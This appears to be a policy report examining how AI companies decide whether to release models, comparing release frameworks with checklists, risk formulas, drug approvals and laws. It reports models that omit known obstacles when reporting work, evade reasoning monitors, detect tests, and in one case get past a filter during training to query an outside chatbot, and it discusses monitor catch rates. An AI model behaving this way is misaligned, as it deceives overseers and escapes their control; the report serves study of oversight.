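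A separate standard for alignment is the more likely explanation, and OpenAI's treatment of a sister model supports it. In October, the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, even though it rated Terra Critical in cybersecurity, the highest danger rating in the same framework. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra kept the protections built for GPT-6 Astra. It also reports OpenAI's claim that Terra was more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to admit what it could not do. The model that OpenAI withheld had fallen short in both respects.

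OpenAI gave up a launch it had already planned, shortly before its developer conference, so the decision is reasonable evidence that the standard had some force. But outsiders cannot tell how strict the standard was, because neither Jain's reported remarks nor the November post gives the score that GPT-6.1 Astra got or the score it needed.

A single pass mark might not be very informative anyway. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when tested. The rate of bad behaviour in a test is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in use. But models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in use, so a finding that a new model is worse than its predecessor is more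 trustworthy than a claim that it misbehaves in a given percentage of tasks. Rai describes the result on deception as a comparison of this kind. OpenAI adds that it bases deployment decisions on much more than test scores, including what it observes during training and internal use.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had used the interval of nearly two months to establish stronger safeguards. The system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. The new model was also better at evading some monitoring of its reasoning and showed more signs of detecting when someone was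 testing it.

Leaving out obstacles is a fault in how a model communicates about its work, one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standard. The new model may have had a much milder version of the fault, OpenAI may have decided that better monitoring compensated for it, or OpenAI may have relaxed the standard. The card compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, but readers would need the same figures for the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra to know whether the standard changed.

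thezvi gives OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement, a first for a model released outside the company. He doubts, however, that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if it mattered most. Because the company has not published its alignment standard in a form that others can apply, he can argue that the standard is too low but has no way to show that OpenAI failed to meet it.

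### Stricter, laxer and later amended

| Release | What the existing criteria required | What decided it | Whether the criteria changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nothing specific | Fear of misuse, then a planned schedule | OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023 to 2025 |
| GPT-4o update | No framework threshold applied, and the launch tests looked good | Users' approval, then complaints about flattery | New launch rules and sycophancy tests |
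| Mythos Preview | No limit on general release | The model's skill at hacking | No hacking threshold as of July 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No clause publicly cited | Poor results on scope and honest reporting | Published tests of both, but no new framework by late October |

OpenAI was stricter than any written rule required with GPT-2 and GPT-6.1 Astra, as was Anthropic with Mythos. OpenAI was lax in launching the GPT-4o update because it let good test results outweigh the doubts of people whose job was to notice what the tests missed, not because it overruled a failed test.

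No company in these four cases knowingly released a model that had failed its formal criteria, but this is weak evidence that judgement usually leans towards caution. A company that holds back a model has good reason to announce the decision. A company that wants to release one can often interpret its criteria so that the model passes, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the release then appears to comply with the framework.

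The companies mostly responded to these cases by changing something other than the framework. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion, which covered part of what the company had feared from GPT-2. The 2025 version dropped the category and left the problem to other policies. The separate governance framework that OpenAI published in 2026 covers manipulation again. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed its launch rules, which it can revise without changing the framework. The tests it described for GPT-6.2 measure whether a model misleads users about obstacles or exceeds its permissions. But in late October, more than two months after OpenAI had said it would rewrite the April 2025 framework, Help Net Security was still citing that version.

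Companies can revise launch rules and tests faster than a framework, which helps when a new fault appears, but outsiders then have less to hold a company to. It is unclear whether California's requirement to follow a published framework extends to a standard that an executive describes to a newspaper. Anthropic has left the gap that Mythos exposed entirely to judgement. If its next model is equally good at hacking, whoever is managing the company will again be free to decide whether to restrict it.

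## What studies of checklists and structured judgement in other professions show

Surgeons, forensic psychologists and drug regulators have used written criteria for longer than AI companies have, and researchers have measured some of the results. Their studies cover checklists, formulas that combine evidence into a prediction, and structured judgement, in which an expert considers a fixed list of factors before deciding. Most of this research concerns decisions that professionals make thousands of times a year. An AI company releases only a few advanced models a year, so the findings apply only partly to release decisions.

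### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team confirms them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Team members check, for example, that they have the right patient, that someone has given any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and that no sponge is missing at the end.

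*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to rural Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Staff also carried out basic steps more often. The share of patients given antibiotics properly rose from 56% to 83%, and the share for whom staff completed all six tracked steps rose from 34% to 57%.

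The study by Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals working without the list over the same months, so part of the improvement may have had other causes. Staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study. Having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the result, but the researchers could not rule out a broader effect of being studied. At one hospital, staff already completed all six steps for 94% of patients, and that share stayed the same, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The list may have improved teamwork in ways nobody measured, or something else may have changed.

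A much larger study in Ontario found almost no benefit. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after the hospitals adopted a checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reports that complications went from 3.86% to 3.82% and deaths from 0.71% to 0.65%. Neither change was statistically significant. An effect like the one in the eight hospitals would have lowered Ontario's complication rate to about 2.5%, and the study was large enough to detect it. Based on a simple calculation from the published rates, a relative fall in complications of more than about 5% is unlikely.

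Ontario's hospitals may have had less to gain. De Jager and colleagues reviewed 25 studies and found that deaths fell significantly in three quarters of those from developing countries but in none from developed ones. Most of the studies were weak, and only four had a control group over the same period. One of the better studies suggests that rich countries can benefit too. In this Norwegian trial of 5,295 operations, surgical departments were randomly ordered to start using the checklist one after another, following training, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. A later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, includes a Scottish study that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths.

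Another possible explanation is that some teams completed the form without doing the checks. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. Most saw benefits in the list, but they also said teams often skipped parts of it, and several said staff marked it complete anyway. One Ontario surgeon explained that a nurse who left it incomplete could expect a manager to ask why the operation had gone ahead. Fewer than one in ten of those invited were interviewed, so the answers may not be typical. Observers elsewhere saw similar behaviour, however. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes a nurse in a low-income country who filled in the form almost without speaking to the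 team. In the study's British hospitals, staff read the checks aloud, but some colleagues were absent or carried on with other work.

In the last hours before a launch, staff at an AI company could use this kind of checklist to confirm that the tests ran on the version they are about to release, that its filters are on, and that somebody on duty can withdraw it. The checklist might have caught the bug that limited how much text some of Anthropic's models could work with during tests. Tarn would run the same risk as the Canadian hospitals if the person completing the checklist had to explain any delay to the head of product.

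The surgical checklist helps teams complete steps that nearly everyone already agrees are right. None of its items covers whether the patient should have the operation. A surgeon who wants to operate on a frail man of 85 and an anaesthetist who thinks it too dangerous could confirm all 19 items and still disagree. The list might reveal the disagreement, because it requires both of them to state their concerns before the first incision, but it has no rule for deciding between them. The evidence that checklists save lives therefore concerns how well teams carry out a decision. Participants in the AI fairness study wanted a checklist that, like the surgical one, would give people a regular occasion to raise concerns.

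### Formulas and expert judgement

A psychologist predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend can weigh the evidence herself or enter it into a formula fitted to past cases. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared the two methods for predictions about health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%.

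Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, had reached a similar conclusion from 136 studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered only predictions by mental health practitioners, found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods across 67 studies from 56 years of research. The advantage of statistical methods is therefore consistent but often modest.

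Experts still have a role, because a formula can use their impressions as data. An interviewer might rate a prisoner's hostility from 1 to 5, and the formula would combine her rating with his age and criminal record. People seem good at collecting information but worse at combining it, partly because they give the same fact different weights on different days.

This method would suit some release decisions, such as OpenAI's decision on the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, when test results were good but testers had doubts. A company in that position could ask its testers to score every update from 0 to 10, then record how many users complained. After 50 updates, it could calculate how well the testers' scores had predicted complaints and how much the other tests added. Updates are frequent and complaints arrive within days, so the company would soon learn whether its formula worked.

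The researchers who built the formulas for reoffending could check the later records of thousands of prisoners. There is no comparable record for catastrophic misuse. Suppose Tarn has released 12 models and none has contributed to an attack. If the true chance of an attack were 22% per release, Tarn would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in 12 releases (0.78¹²). At the usual 95% level, its record therefore does not rule out a risk of more than one in five per release. To rule out a risk above one in 10,000 in the same way, Tarn would need about 30,000 releases without an attack, and the releases would all have to be alike.

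The exact weights in a formula often matter little. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas giving every factor the same weight frequently predicted better than experts did. Tarn could likewise score a model on five risk factors and add up the scores, without any past attacks to learn from. But unlike Dawes, Tarn could not check its formula against what later happened, so if it had left out an important factor, it might not find out until an attack took place. The formula would make Tarn's decisions consistent, which has some value, but it might also repeat the same error in each one.

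Even an accurate prediction does not fully settle a decision. Two parole board members can agree that a prisoner has a 15% chance of committing a violent offence and still vote differently, because one gives more weight to the prisoner's freedom.

### Structured judgement of violence risk

Forensic psychologists developed structured professional judgement as a compromise between formulas and unaided judgement. The best-known instrument for assessing the risk of violence is the HCR-20. An assessor considers 20 factors: ten historical factors, such as earlier violence; five clinical factors about the person's present state, such as how well he understands his illness; and five risk management factors about his future, such as where he will live and who will support him. She then rates the overall risk as low, moderate or high. The manual has no rule for adding up the factors, because a single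 one, such as a specific threat against a former partner, may outweigh all the others.

Some safety frameworks list considerations and leave the conclusion to a named person. Douglas, Ogloff and Hart (2003) studied a similar arrangement, in which assessors rated 20 factors and made an overall judgement of risk for each of 100 patients released from a Canadian forensic hospital. Two assessors' overall ratings agreed at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The overall ratings predicted violence better than the sum of the 20 factors did, so in this study the assessors' discretion improved the prediction.

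Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) combined 118 samples covering more than 45,000 sexual offenders. Formulas predicted reoffending most accurately, followed by structured professional judgement and then unaided judgement. In the few studies where assessors had adjusted a formula's score for cases they thought were exceptional, the adjusted scores were less accurate than the original ones.

The two findings are compatible. An assessor who considers each factor and then forms a view may notice how the factors combine in one person. An assessor who overrides a tested formula discards information from thousands of earlier cases, often because of a detail that seems important to her. AI frameworks are more like the HCR-20, since chief executives have no tested formula to override. But the HCR-20's defenders can cite follow-up studies of assessors' final ratings, whereas nobody has followed up enough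 AI releases to know whether a chief executive's final rating is any good.

Assessors can also disagree when they have a stake in the result. Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with two standard risk instruments, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The gap was larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which required more judgement, than on an instrument that mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions.

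The participants in this experiment were trained, used the same criteria, read the same files and knew only which side was paying them. A company's risk assessors are paid by the model's developer, often for years, and many may own shares in it. They may also care deeply about safety, which could counteract any bias towards the company, so the experiment does not establish that they understate risk. But it suggests that loyalty has less room to influence a factual criterion, such as whether a filter survived 500 hours of attack, than a judgement about whether risk is "sufficiently minimized".

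### A drug approved against its advisers' vote

Drug regulators' work resembles an AI release decision more closely than that of surgeons or psychologists. Regulators decide under uncertainty whether a product reaches the public, while a company waits for the answer. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explain their reasoning in a standard benefit-risk template, with headings for the disease, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. The template does not weight these headings.

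The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows how experts can disagree under such a system. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. The company's later analysis of the full data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial found no benefit. About 40% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling or small bleeds on their scans, many without symptoms.

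In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether it was reasonable, in view of all the evidence, to treat the successful trial as the main proof that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. Within the agency, the clinical team was favourable but the statistical reviewer was opposed.

The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 under its accelerated approval rules, which allow it to rely on a substitute measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The drug clearly removed amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged that this was likely enough to help them. It had not asked the committee about accelerated approval, and three committee members resigned. In December, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against approving the drug.

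The advisers judged whether the trials had shown a benefit, and the FDA judged whether removing amyloid would probably lead to one. Each side could defend its answer to its own question. The FDA's view later gained some support when a similar drug, lecanemab, cleared amyloid and modestly slowed decline in a trial. But that result came more than a year after the decision, and Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024.

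A single case cannot show how often regulators overrule their advisers, and this one attracted attention because it was unusual. It does show that experts can still disagree in a mature system with legal standards, public votes and large randomised trials. The outcome depended more on which of two valid standards was chosen than on how either was applied. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it decided where to place the burden of proof for GPT-5.3-Codex. The FDA at least had to publish its reviewers' disagreements and the advisers' votes, so outsiders could see what the decision had depended on.

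### The bird flu papers

Publishing a dangerous scientific result is closer to publishing a model's weights, because neither can be undone. In 2011, two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets respond to flu similarly to humans, and the researchers wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. Critics feared that others could learn from the papers how to cause one.

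The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board had already proposed criteria for such cases in 2007, including how someone could misuse the information, how soon, how serious the harm would be and what benefits publication would bring. It had also listed the available choices: publish the paper in full, change its content, delay it or withhold it.

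In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In March 2012 it considered revised versions of the papers and supported publishing both in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared within three months.

The board reversed its position partly because of new evidence. The revised papers made it clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and the board heard that the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild. The board had also hoped that the full details could go only to the scientists and officials who needed them, but the government had found no workable way to do this. Members who had preferred restricted access therefore had to choose between full publication and none.

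One dissenting member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the government had arranged the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. Other members thought they had simply received better information. The six who voted against Fouchier's paper had heard the same presentations and used the same list as the twelve who voted for it.

The criteria separated the chance of misuse from the benefits and from the means of publication, which helped the board explain what had changed between its two votes. Similar criteria could do the same for AI release decisions. But they did not specify how much risk was worth accepting for better surveillance, and the members had to decide that by majority vote on Fouchier's paper. An AI company that hosts its model can give a few vetted users access without giving them a copy, a middle option that the board lost. The company would lose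 it too if it published the weights.

### Agreement between raters of AI risk

Researchers could test whether an AI framework is determinate as they have tested the HCR-20, by asking several people to apply it separately to the same evidence. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) offers seven criteria they could use, such as credibility, robustness and transparency, with 21 more specific indicators, though the rubric is for grading frameworks and not individual releases. Graders give a framework one of six grades on each criterion, from A for the gold standard to F for substandard.

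The rubric's designers acknowledge that their criteria are hard to measure and that graders may score inconsistently. They expect the middle grades to be the hardest to tell apart. They chose not to weight the criteria, and point out that a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it earned an A for everything else.

In that example, two graders could agree on every individual grade and still reach very different overall scores, depending on how they combined the grades. If an A counts as five points and an F as none, five As and two Fs average 3.6, which is between a B and a C. The rubric also mentions multiplying the scores for three broad categories instead. One of these, effectiveness, consists only of credibility and robustness, which both got Fs, so the same framework would score zero.

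*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes three ways to collect grades. In a survey, ideally of more than 20 experts, each expert grades alone. In a Delphi study, experts grade alone, see each other's grades and reasons, discuss them and then grade again. In an audit, independent experts grade with access to confidential documents and interviews with staff. The rubric's designers did not carry out any of these, so they have no figures on how far graders agree. They warn that experts in a Delphi study may move towards a prominent colleague's view instead of the best argument. A test of whether the criteria themselves produce agreement should therefore use the grades given before the discussion.

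Stelling and colleagues published reasons for the scores they gave twelve companies, so a second rater could check the scores against those reasons. Anthropic's survey of 18 employees about Mythos Preview was closer to a real decision, because people with similar access to the model answered the same question, but it was too small and informal to measure how reliable such answers are.

A high rate of agreement could also be misleading, because most release decisions are easy. Suppose two reviewers separately judge 100 past models under Tarn's framework. They agree to release 85 and withhold five, and they split on the other ten, with each reviewer releasing five of those. They agree 90% of the time, but two people who each released 90 models at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance, divides their agreement beyond chance (8 points) by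 the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (18 points), which gives 0.44. They agreed on only five of the 15 models that at least one of them wanted to withhold, so a framework can produce high overall agreement and still leave most contested decisions unsettled.

None of these studies asked several people to decide on the same AI release, but Tarn could do so in a simple experiment. It could send 60 outside reviewers a file on a past model, with its test results and safeguards, and give a randomly chosen half of them its framework as well. If the framework determines the answer, nearly all of those 30 should reach the same decision, while the other 30 should be more divided. The reviewers would write down their reasons, so that Tarn could see whether those who disagreed had interpreted a word differently, doubted a test or accepted a different level of risk. Following Murrie and colleagues,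 Tarn could tell half of each group that the developer was paying them and the other half that a regulator was.

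## Whether a framework binds the company that wrote it

A company can rewrite its own framework, so the framework restrains the company only if departing from it has consequences, such as lost trust, a fine or a court order. If all 30 reviewers who saw Tarn's framework reached the same decision, Tarn would know that the framework was determinate, but its board could still amend the text the next morning and release the model under the new version.

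### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep their risks below acceptable levels. Version 3, from February 2026, removed that language. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund identify the company's main reason as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by acting together but each loses by acting alone.

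Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. It expects that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes the conclusion in Anthropic's policy that this could produce "a world that is less safe".

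Anthropic also thought no company could build some of the later safeguards alone. RAND considers its strictest security level, which would protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped governments would help by the time its models were dangerous enough to need such safeguards, but it found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

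The argument depends on how much good the company does by staying in the race. Suppose Tarn's models would add a 2% chance of catastrophe over a year, and its rivals' models a further 5%. If Tarn pauses, its rivals take its customers and grow faster, and their models add 6% instead of 5%. If Tarn continues and its safety research cuts the rivals' risk by a tenth, the total is 6.5%, so pausing is safer. If the research cuts their risk by a third, the total is about 5.3%, and continuing is safer. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company with investors has a reason to overestimate it. A company that matches its rivals' speed may also become less careful than it was when it made the estimate.

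Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought that a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and that a report calling the risk too high but still justifying deployment would not get the same reaction.

Williams and Freund became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. The company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used an escape clause to proceed anyway. They preferred a third option, dropping the promise openly and adding new reports on risk. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they point out that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. They add that if only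 regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has.

Some people had understood the promise as binding, and a few recalled Anthropic employees telling them that it was. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and failed to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, replied that a voluntary pause was never a core goal and that he expected a new kind of policy to change a great deal. A footnote in the old text partly supports him, because it let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Still, someone who expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds might not have expected it to remove the consequence of crossing them.

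Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it didn't break the rule. But a promise to pause restrains a company only when pausing is expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise as that time approaches, outsiders should treat it as a statement of what the company currently intends. Williams and Freund also say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even version 3's unconditional commitments.

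### How clauses about competitors work

A competitor clause makes a company's safeguards depend on what other developers do. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's clause began as a narrow exception and became the structure of the policy.

| Policy | How competitors affect Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|
| First version | Anthropic might relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
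| Second version | It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without "equivalent" protection |
| Version 3 | It keeps a modest set of safeguards whatever others do, and adopts stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead |

Versions 2 and 3 of Anthropic's framework produce the same result when competitors have already acted. Under both, Anthropic has strong safeguards if everyone else adopts them, but may use weaker ones if a competitor races ahead without them.

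Versions 2 and 3 lead to different results when no company has acted yet. Suppose Tarn and its only serious rival would each accept strong safeguards if the other did too. Under a clause like version 2's, both start with strong safeguards and neither has grounds to drop them. With a rule like version 3's, they start with weaker safeguards and each waits for the other to go first, although both would prefer the stronger arrangement. The older clause also has a weakness, because it lets both companies lower their protection if a single careless newcomer appears.

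Someone also has to decide when the clause applies. Tarn would need to know what its rival's unreleased model can do, which the rival has good reason to keep secret. It would then have to judge whether the rival's protection is equivalent. If Tarn's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stops 95%, the head of product can call them equivalent because they are only four percentage points apart, while the head of biosecurity can object that the rival's filter misses five times as many requests.

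OpenAI attached more conditions to a similar clause when it updated its framework in 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and conclude that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The public acknowledgment is the easiest of these conditions to check. OpenAI itself judges whether an increase in risk is meaningful, and small adjustments can add up, as they can with open models.

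Version 3 also contains a clause that could raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and can match them at comparable cost. Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy the clause.

### When frameworks changed what companies did

The best evidence that a framework can restrain the company that wrote it comes from Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reports that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own level 3 standard, which it put into effect in May 2025. The company had wanted the policy to be a "forcing function", a requirement that staff finish safety work before launching a model.

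A filter of this kind takes work from researchers, the engineers who run the product, and the staff who deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocks, and each group has other priorities. If a written requirement makes the filter a condition of launch, nobody has to persuade each group separately that it is worth the trouble.

Anthropic is judging its own policy here, and it cannot show what it would have built without one. Other companies have adopted similar classifiers. That may mean frameworks spread good practice, as Anthropic believes, or that any large developer would have seen the need. Anthropic describes the cost of the level 3 safeguards as reasonable. The policy pushed the company to build safeguards when compliance was manageable, but Anthropic rewrote it when it expected the next levels to be prohibitively difficult.

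OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several measures that followed the attack on Hugging Face and the first evidence about Astra:

- Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research systems for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume.
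- It required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August.
- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
- It kept its largest planned run of such training on hold while it gathered more evidence of good behaviour from smaller ones.

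OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI then suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

The *Preparedness Framework* most clearly explains the restrictions on Astra. OpenAI linked the stricter security, and a new duty to monitor Astra whenever it used tools, to its decision that the model might be Critical. The first pause and the September pause followed incidents, and a company with no framework might also have paused. OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra evidence as reasons for slowing its training, so nobody can cleanly separate the framework's effect from that of the embarrassment.

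The attack seems to have changed OpenAI's monitoring more than the company's framework did. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and left out some training and testing that involved tools. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The company now monitors all such training and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. OpenAI had its current framework for more than a year before the attack without adopting that requirement.

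The pauses are still evidence that frameworks are more than publicity. OpenAI delayed its own research at what it called great cost, and cited the category "Critical" as a reason. Axios said this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In the same August post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together and cover training as well as deployment. Press reports called this a rewrite. Constantin noted that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

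OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework by late November 2026. It designated Astra as Critical under the old text in September and continued to add requirements outside that text. Those additions may well make its models safer, but critics have to choose between holding OpenAI to a document it considers out of date and holding it to newer practices that it has described in blog posts and can change with another post.

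A framework also needs people to carry it out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. An outsider could not tell who was right by reading the *Preparedness Framework*, because a company can reorganise its staff without changing the text.

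### What the laws add

California's SB 53 sets penalties for AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, reviews its safeguards before release and uses outside assessors. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk (Williams and Freund). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any covered company.

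SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by numerical thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and both terms are open to dispute. More importantly, the law sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. It also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause and still comply with the law by publishing the change and explaining it.

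It is also unclear which promises the law covers. Anthropic has a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for its legal duties, and OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI writes that its governance framework and its *Preparedness Framework* together describe its practices, but that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and include practices the law doesn't require. If the law covers only a company's compliance document, stricter promises in its other framework may have no legal force. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, concerned the *Preparedness Framework*.

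New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments negotiated with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

"Unreasonable" would have needed interpretation too, but American courts have experience with the word. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Tarn would be using the same formula if it added safeguards whenever they cost less than the expected loss. A court applying the formula would face the same dispute as Tarn's staff about how large the loss might be, but it would have no stake in the release, and its ruling would bind Tarn.

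The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to a rule about release. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to proceed with a model only if the company determines that the systemic risks are "acceptable". It has to set its own criteria in advance and justify them. The criteria must include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached, and the company has to allow a safety margin for uncertain tests. It then sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office.

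A signatory that waited to see the results before defining "acceptable" would therefore break the Code. It could still choose a lax definition at the start, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the justification was good enough. Signing is voluntary, but every provider of a model with systemic risk has duties under the AI Act itself. The European Commission can enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

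### How a safety case is built and who judges it

Some companies now use safety cases to justify a judgement that risk is acceptable. A safety case starts with a claim about one model in one setting, such as "our engineers can use this model without it sabotaging their work". It divides that claim into smaller ones that together would establish it, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions. A reviewer can then object that the evidence is weak, that an assumption is false, or that the smaller claims could all be true without establishing the main one.

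Four claims that the evaluation company Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI show how the parts of such a case depend on one another. thezvi quotes them from OpenAI's announcement. They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work secretly against its developer's controls:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while staff were using them.
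4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is only as strong as the fourth. Suppose Tarn's monitor has flagged no attempts in six months. If the monitor has an independent 60% chance of catching each attempt, a model that made three attempts would go unnoticed only about 6% of the time (0.4³). If the chance is 10%, the model would go unnoticed about 73% of the time (0.9³). The clean record is therefore good evidence at the 60% catch rate but almost worthless at 10%, so a reviewer should ask for tests of the monitor before giving the record much weight.

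By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. At each stage, it reviews whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". During training, OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, so it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computer environments. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of these sandboxes, and it thinks a responsible developer should keep the most advanced models off the live internet at this stage. Once people use a model for practical work, that isolation is no longer possible, so the safety case depends more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the product.

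OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. They also give an objector something specific to challenge, such as the evidence that a sandbox is secure. But the company writes the safety case and decides whether the protections are "sufficient", with oversight from its board committee. In British nuclear regulation, the operator also writes the safety case, but an independent regulator examines it and can refuse permission to start the plant.

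### What the embedded assessors may see and publish

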